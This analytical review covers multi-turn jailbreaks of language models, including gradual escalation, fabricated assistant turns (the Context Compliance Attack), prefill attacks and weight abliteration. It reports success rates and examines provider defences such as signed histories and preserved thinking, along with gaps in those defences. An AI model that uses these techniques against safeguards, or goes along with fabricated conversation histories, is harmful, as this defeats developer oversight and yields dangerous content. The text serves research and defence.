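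On most of these models, the attacker could jump straight from mild questions to the harmful request. This counts against the idea that models comply because each step is too small to notice. It doesn't rule out consistency, because Freedman and Fraser's residents also went from a small request to a large one with nothing in between, and the effect still appeared.

Asking the questions in random order worked very badly on the Vicuna models. A severe question near the start may have caused a refusal that led to others, but the results don't show whether this happened.

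The researchers also kept the final level of harm fixed and varied the size of the steps. Even steps did best on average, with 90% success at the end, but not on every model. On Llama 3, a schedule with its largest step at the end reached 96%, against 68% for even steps. On Qwen2, the same schedule reached 28%, against 100% for even steps. A general human-like tendency wouldn't obviously produce such different results. Some of the variation may be noise, though, since steadily rising questions had reached 82% on Llama 3 in the other test.

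### Removing the history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested more directly how much conversation history matters. They used GPT-5 to produce 1,500 five-message conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. They sent each full conversation to seven models, and then sent only its last message. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Illegal activities, last message only | Illegal activities, full conversation | Offensive content, last message only | Offensive content, full conversation |
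|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

For illegal activities, the history raised success on all five OpenAI models, by 19 percentage points on average. In the full conversations, the user began with general questions and gave a professional reason for asking before making the harmful request. The last message repeated that reason, so it was present with or without the history, and the increase must come from something else in the earlier exchanges. It could be the model's own cooperative answers, or the general questions making the subject seem academic. The comparison can't separate these from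 each other or from the conversation's length, because removing the history removes all three.

For offensive content, including the earlier messages raised the success rate by only about one percentage point on average across the OpenAI models, and lowered it on GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. Those messages mostly expressed confusion rather than making increasingly large requests, so they should have little effect if consistency is why escalation works. But the last message alone succeeded at least 71% of the time on these models, which left less room for an increase.

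Kumarappan and Mujoo describe Gemini 2.5 Flash as nearly immune and attribute this to a safety design that judges requests on their own merits. The results don't establish this, because the model refused almost everything in both conditions, which left little room for an effect of history to appear. Later models from the same companies may not share the resistance. In Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both complied more often after persuasion.

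While designing the conversations, Kumarappan and Mujoo noticed that more mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals. They give no figures for this, but it fits the idea that escalation works by keeping a request's purpose inconspicuous. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that repeated exposure makes a model less likely to refuse.

They propose a defence called "pretext stripping", in which a safety system rechecks the last message without the earlier conversation. This could help with their own conversations, which end in an explicit request. It would do little against Crescendo, where the last message may ask only for a paragraph about "it".

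### Harmless inside the model

In July 2025, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft looked for an explanation in the numbers that models compute internally, called representations, during Crescendo conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports that models with safety training often represented the replies as more benign than harmful, and did so more often as the conversation went on.

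This finding supports the explanation that escalation works by making a topic look harmless. If a model complied only to stay consistent, one might expect it to represent the reply as harmful and produce it anyway. The finding also fits the small experiment on swearing in the original Crescendo paper, where compliance almost disappeared when the last message named the swear word instead of calling it "it".

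Bullwinkel and colleagues say their results help explain why defences such as circuit breakers, which developers designed for single-message attacks, generally fail against attacks spread over a conversation. A defence that acts when the model's internal activity looks harmful will not act if that activity looks benign.

The evidence is still indirect. A benign representation may cause the model to comply, or it may only reflect a conversation in which each reply really is a little milder than the answer to a blunt request would be. Researchers could test this by altering the representation while keeping the words the same, then checking whether the model refuses. The findings on Crescendo, which tends to hide its goal, also may not apply to Foot-In-The-Door, which ends by stating its goal openly.

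## 2025 and 2026: providers restrict what clients can rewrite

An attacker who can write the assistant's turns doesn't need to escalate gradually. In March 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that a single fabricated reply was enough to jailbreak nearly every model they tried.

### One fabricated offer

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) presents a method called the Context Compliance Attack. The client writes a short conversation about a sensitive subject, including the assistant's turn. That turn contains a few remarks on the subject, a statement that the assistant could say more, and a yes-or-no question offering the restricted material. The user's next message accepts the offer.

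In a harmless version, the user asks about playful insults. In the fabricated reply, the assistant briefly discusses them and asks whether the user would like to be called a jerk. The user answers "yes". As in Crescendo, the user's last message contains nothing objectionable. But Crescendo has to get each reply from the model itself, while this attack needs only one request and no search for the right wording.

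Microsoft's blog post about the attack, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, lists results on ten tasks for 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other developers. The researchers gave each model five tries at each task, counted the task as completed if any try worked, and checked the outputs by hand. The attack succeeded in 162 of the 200 combinations of model and task. Eight models completed all ten tasks, another ten completed between six and nine, and only the two Llama 2 models completed none. The total is approximate because the paper, which covers 18 models and 11 tasks, reports different results for some of the same combinations.

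Counting the best of five tries can inflate a success rate, but that probably matters little here, because Russinovich and Salem say most tasks succeeded on the first try.

A bigger weakness is that they report no results for the same requests without a fabricated reply. Many models might have completed the milder tasks anyway, such as a rant about inflation full of swearing, or a story in which one man cuts another in a fight. Developers train models to refuse others, such as a recipe for a poison, so the attack clearly had some effect. The study shows that the vulnerability was widespread, but with ten or eleven tasks and no control, it doesn't measure how much the fabricated reply added.

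Llama 2 7B resisted one fabricated offer here, but it had often given in to ten fabricated examples in the earlier experiment by Wei, Wang and colleagues.

Russinovich and Salem add that once a model has given restricted information on one subject, it may become more likely to discuss related ones. They give no figures for this.

### Services that store the conversation themselves

Microsoft states that ChatGPT and its own Copilot are not susceptible to fabricated replies because both keep the conversation on their servers. It doesn't report testing either one, but the claim follows from how they work, since users can type only their own turns and can't insert a reply from the assistant.

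The service provides this protection, not the model. GPT-4o, which was also available in ChatGPT, completed nine of the ten tasks in Microsoft's table. Someone who wanted to use the attack on it could buy API access instead of using the website.

Microsoft also recommends filters on the model's input and output, including the ones it sells. A filter that reads the earlier messages could help, since the fabricated offer names the restricted material. Microsoft doesn't say how often its filters caught the attack.

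### Server-side history and signed messages

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies for models that people reach through an API. One is server-side history, which ChatGPT already uses.

They warn that storing every user's chats would be expensive, but OpenAI already saves API responses by default, so a large provider can evidently afford it. Developers' needs may be a greater obstacle. A developer who wants to shorten an old conversation, or show the model some sample answers, needs a way to change what the provider has stored. If the provider lets developers load saved chats from their own databases, they can also load fabricated ones. Some customers don't want the provider to keep their data at all.

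The other remedy is a cryptographic signature, which lets the client keep the history but not change it unnoticed. With each reply, the provider uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the whole conversation so far:

tag = F(secret key, message 1, message 2, …, message n)

The client returns the tag with its next request, and the provider repeats the calculation on the history it receives. If the client has changed "goofball" to another word, the result no longer matches the tag, and the client can't compute a new tag without the key. The provider has to store the key but not the conversations, which is why Russinovich and Salem consider signatures easier to scale.

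The tag has to cover the whole conversation. If it covered only the reply, a client could get a genuine "Yes, of course" from the model in a harmless chat and move that reply to another chat.

Signatures would restrict developers much as server-side history would. Sample answers written by the developer and histories the developer had summarised to save space would have no valid tag. The provider could accept unsigned turns for these uses, but then a forger could send them too.

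Neither remedy prevents gradual escalation. If a user coaxes the model into saying "You're a goofball", the provider stores or signs that reply like any other.

### Anthropic withdraws prefill

The first major restriction Anthropic introduced in 2026 applied to prefill, where the client writes the start of the model's next reply, and not to the conversation history. In November 2025, Anthropic's prefill guide still described it as a "powerful technique" and included the advice that "a little prefilling goes a long way".

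On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without support for prefilling. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention this in one sentence and give no reason. As Laravel News reported, the API returns an error for prefilled requests. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, also return an error.

Models already on sale still accepted prefill. Anthropic retired several of them over the next six months, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February to Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, so developers gradually lost the option of staying with an older model to keep using it.

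Structured outputs came out of beta a week before Anthropic launched Opus 4.6. The feature replaces prefill for its most common use, because a developer can specify the format of the data instead of writing the opening bracket of the reply. It doesn't replace prefill for keeping a character in role, which developers can try to do through instructions.

The change still caused trouble for some software. In June 2026, a user of the coding tool Antigravity complained in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, that most requests to the model were failing with an error that the conversation "must end with a user message". Opus 4.6 had rejected prefill since its launch four months earlier, so the cause was more likely a change in the tool.

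Anthropic came closest to explaining the decision in its system card for Opus 4.6, where it wrote that prefill "was a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". It described the withdrawal as part of an API change and didn't say outright that misuse was the reason. Anthropic may also have had a technical motive. Newer Claude models reason before they answer, and a client that writes the start of the answer leaves no obvious place for that reasoning.

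### What the system card reports about fabricated replies

According to the same passage of the card, the API change does not stop every form of prefill. Anthropic distinguishes "partial-turn" prefill, in which the client starts the next reply, from "full-turn" prefill, in which the client sends a falsified history where the model has already cooperated with misuse. Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable to full-turn prefill, "though to a lesser degree than other models". The card gives no success rate for either kind, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

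In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI model investigates each target model about 2,400 times. The auditor can fabricate the target's earlier replies, and it can still prefill Opus 4.6, although customers can't. Anthropic kept prefill for the auditor because it helps draw out the model's descriptions of itself. It told the model that scores the transcripts not to count behaviour after a prefill towards many of the criteria, since nobody outside the company could exploit prefill. For all the models in the comparison, it also told the auditor to use more fabricated replies and less prefill than in earlier audits.

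These adjustments make the scores better reflect what customers can do with each model. But because of them, a lower misuse score for Opus 4.6 does not necessarily mean that the model itself resists prefill better than its predecessors.

Another test in the card is relevant to fabricated replies, though Anthropic designed it for a different purpose. The company looked for conversations in which Claude gave in to a request it would have refused without the preceding exchanges. Over a week of live comparisons, Opus 4.6 did this less often than Opus 4.5 in conversations that users had rated or classifiers had flagged.

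Anthropic then took conversations in which Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had behaved badly, and had Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 write new replies, five times each. This time Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5 at holding its boundaries. Another model had written the earlier assistant turns, so for Opus they were effectively fabricated, though no one had meant to deceive it. Opus 4.6 may have improved mostly at not starting to behave badly, and be no better than Opus 4.5 at stopping bad behavior that another model has started. However, the two tests used different conversations, so the difference could have other causes.

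### Preserved thinking

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 with a check on conversation history that it calls preserved thinking. The check resembles the signed history Russinovich and Salem proposed, but the signatures are attached to the model's reasoning, not its visible replies.

Each encrypted reasoning block that the client sends back now carries a signature tied to everything before it. According to Anthropic's technical guide, the signature covers the developer's instructions, the list of tools, every earlier message and the previous reasoning block.

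A mismatch normally produces an error. The client can instead ask the API to drop the affected blocks, in which case the request goes through and the model answers without seeing them. These are the main cases:

| What the client does | What the API does |
|---|---|
| Adds a message at the end | Accepts the request |
| Edits, moves or deletes an earlier message and keeps the reasoning that followed it | Returns an error, or drops that reasoning |
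| Changes the instructions and keeps the reasoning | Returns an error, or drops the reasoning |
| Edits an earlier message and removes all the reasoning | Accepts the request |

The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. The September guide had said that later models would enforce the check for everyone, but Anthropic exempted older accounts again on the three 5.5 models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, an older account using that model gets the error only if the developer opts in.

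### A measure against distillation

Anthropic says it aims to hinder distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. It says it encrypts the blocks because distillers particularly want Claude's reasoning. But a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its earlier reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. Distillers do this on an industrial scale, sometimes with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there.

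On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it. This means someone whose account Anthropic has banned can't easily continue the same transcripts from a new account. The rule also protects private information in the reasoning if a transcript leaks.

The technical guide gives a reason more relevant to jailbreaks, which is that Anthropic doesn't want reasoning produced under one set of instructions to be reused under another, possibly hostile set. Suppose Claude has reasoned that an insult is fine because the user is rehearsing a comedy scene. Preserved thinking prevents a client from keeping that reasoning while removing the comedy scene, which would leave the model to read its own conclusion that the insult is acceptable.

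It does not prevent ordinary fabricated replies, because the API still accepts assistant turns that come without any reasoning.

As Anthropic describes it, the check doesn't cover the visible text of Claude's latest reply, even in an unmodified transcript. Claude writes that text after its reasoning, and each reasoning block's signature covers only what came before the block. The text is covered only once a later reasoning block follows it.

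To close these gaps, Anthropic would have to refuse assistant turns that arrive without valid reasoning, which would also stop developers from writing sample answers. It could instead monitor more closely when such turns appear, but they would be weak evidence of an attack because its guide tells developers to remove reasoning in some situations.

### What the check costs developers

Preserved thinking also gives some idea of what signing the whole history would involve, since many ordinary programs turned out to be editing earlier turns. Some updated the time or the remaining budget in the instructions with every request. Others added a reminder for the model and deleted it on the next request so that reminders wouldn't pile up. Many dropped or summarised the oldest messages when a conversation grew too long, which Anthropic considers the most likely reason a program would need changes.

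Anthropic built replacements for most of these edits. Developers can add new instructions partway through a conversation, set a reminder to expire after one turn, and have the API summarise old messages. A summary made by Anthropic's servers doesn't trigger an error, because the check compares what the client sent, not the shortened version the model reads. Developers can also write their own summary and start again from it without the old reasoning. Anthropic says that for most tasks this works about as well as more elaborate schemes.

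If developers drop the blocks instead, the model may have to redo its earlier reasoning, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of tokens it writes. Keeping the earlier text unchanged also lets the API reuse its previous processing, which lowers costs and response times.

This suggests that a provider could sign complete conversations if it were willing to build similar replacements. Sample answers would be the hardest use to preserve, because a developer's invented reply differs from an attacker's only in content and purpose.

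### OpenAI and Google

By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered server-side history, but neither required it, so a client of either API could still send an assistant turn that the model had never written.

OpenAI handles such turns mainly by training its models. Its rules for model behaviour give assistant messages no authority, whoever wrote them, so a fabricated agreement shouldn't permit anything. Anthropic restricts the interface more, by rejecting prefill on newer models and tying reasoning to its original context. These approaches are compatible, and both companies also use classifiers. Neither has published a test of how often its latest models comply after one fabricated reply, which would be the most useful comparison.

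The clearest evidence about Google comes from Microsoft's study, in which both Gemini models completed nearly every task. Google's API must therefore have accepted fabricated replies in early 2025, but the study is too old to show what the API accepts now. Google also sells access to Claude, and Anthropic's restrictions apply there too. The error message about prefill that the Antigravity user received came through Google's servers, and preserved thinking covers customers of Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft.

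### Prefill on models that people run themselves

These rules don't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In February 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, which they describe as the largest study of prefill to date. They tested 50 models from six developers with 23 kinds of prefill, each in five versions.

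Their main test used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two AI judges rated each answer without seeing the prefill, and an attack counted as successful only if both judged the answer harmful and one also rated it substantially helpful. For comparison, the researchers sent each request plainly 115 times, to match the number of tries in the attacks. Many studies of escalation lack such a comparison.

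The paper gives detailed results for six large recent models. With five tries per request and the most effective kind of prefill for each model, the success rate was about 32% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, 74% for GLM-4.7, and above 90% for the other four. When success with any of the 23 kinds of prefill counted, the rate was 75% for the Qwen3-Next model and close to 100% for nearly all the models.

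Prefill accounted for only part of this. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests harmfully at least once in 115 tries without prefill, so prefill could add little. The gain was much larger on models that usually refused, such as Kimi K2 Thinking. The figure for all 23 kinds also applies only to an attacker who tries every one and can recognise a useful answer.

Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and the choice of prefill mattered much more than size. A general agreement to help that didn't mention the subject succeeded on only about 20% of requests on average across the six models. This suggests that newer models depend less on their first few words than Llama 2 did, although other prefills still got past their training.

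Reasoning models complicate the measurement because several of them wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes. That is appropriate for someone who runs the model at home and can read everything it writes, but the output would be less useful through an API that hides the reasoning.

OpenAI's larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, resisted better when the prefill came at the start of its reasoning, and the attack succeeded 25% of the time. When the attacker skipped the reasoning stage, the success rate rose to at least 99%. Skipping it also made the model less capable. With almost all kinds of prefill, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96%. The researchers point out that many harmful requests need factual knowledge more than reasoning, so this loss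 may offer little protection. A prefill written specifically for the model succeeded on 92% of the harmful requests and lowered its mathematics accuracy by only about five points.

The study relied entirely on automated judges, and a manual check found a few false positives and false negatives. Nobody verified that the harmful answers were correct. Most of the requests were also fairly general, so the results are weaker evidence about specialised technical questions.

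### Why no API rule reaches these models

Anthropic can reject prefill because every request to Claude passes through its servers, where a program checks the request before the model receives it. People who run an open model control that program themselves, so they can have the model continue any text without its developer inspecting it first. They can also switch off a filter on the model's answers or give the model an invented conversation history.

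Russinovich and Salem suggest building signatures into open models, so that the model itself would reject a conversation history without a valid signature. They acknowledge that this would require changing how the model processes its input. Also, if the model runs on the user's computer and signs its replies there, the signing key must be on that computer too, where the user can try to extract it or use it to sign a fabricated reply.

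That leaves the model's training, such as the recovery training that Qi and colleagues tried on Llama 2. The results for gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next suggest that developers have made some progress. But even if a model resists prefill completely, users can still alter its weights to remove refusals. The FAR.AI researchers tested such "abliterated" versions of three models. Without any prefill, these versions answered between 78% and 98% of the harmful requests, about as many as the original versions did when the attacker could try every kind of prefill.
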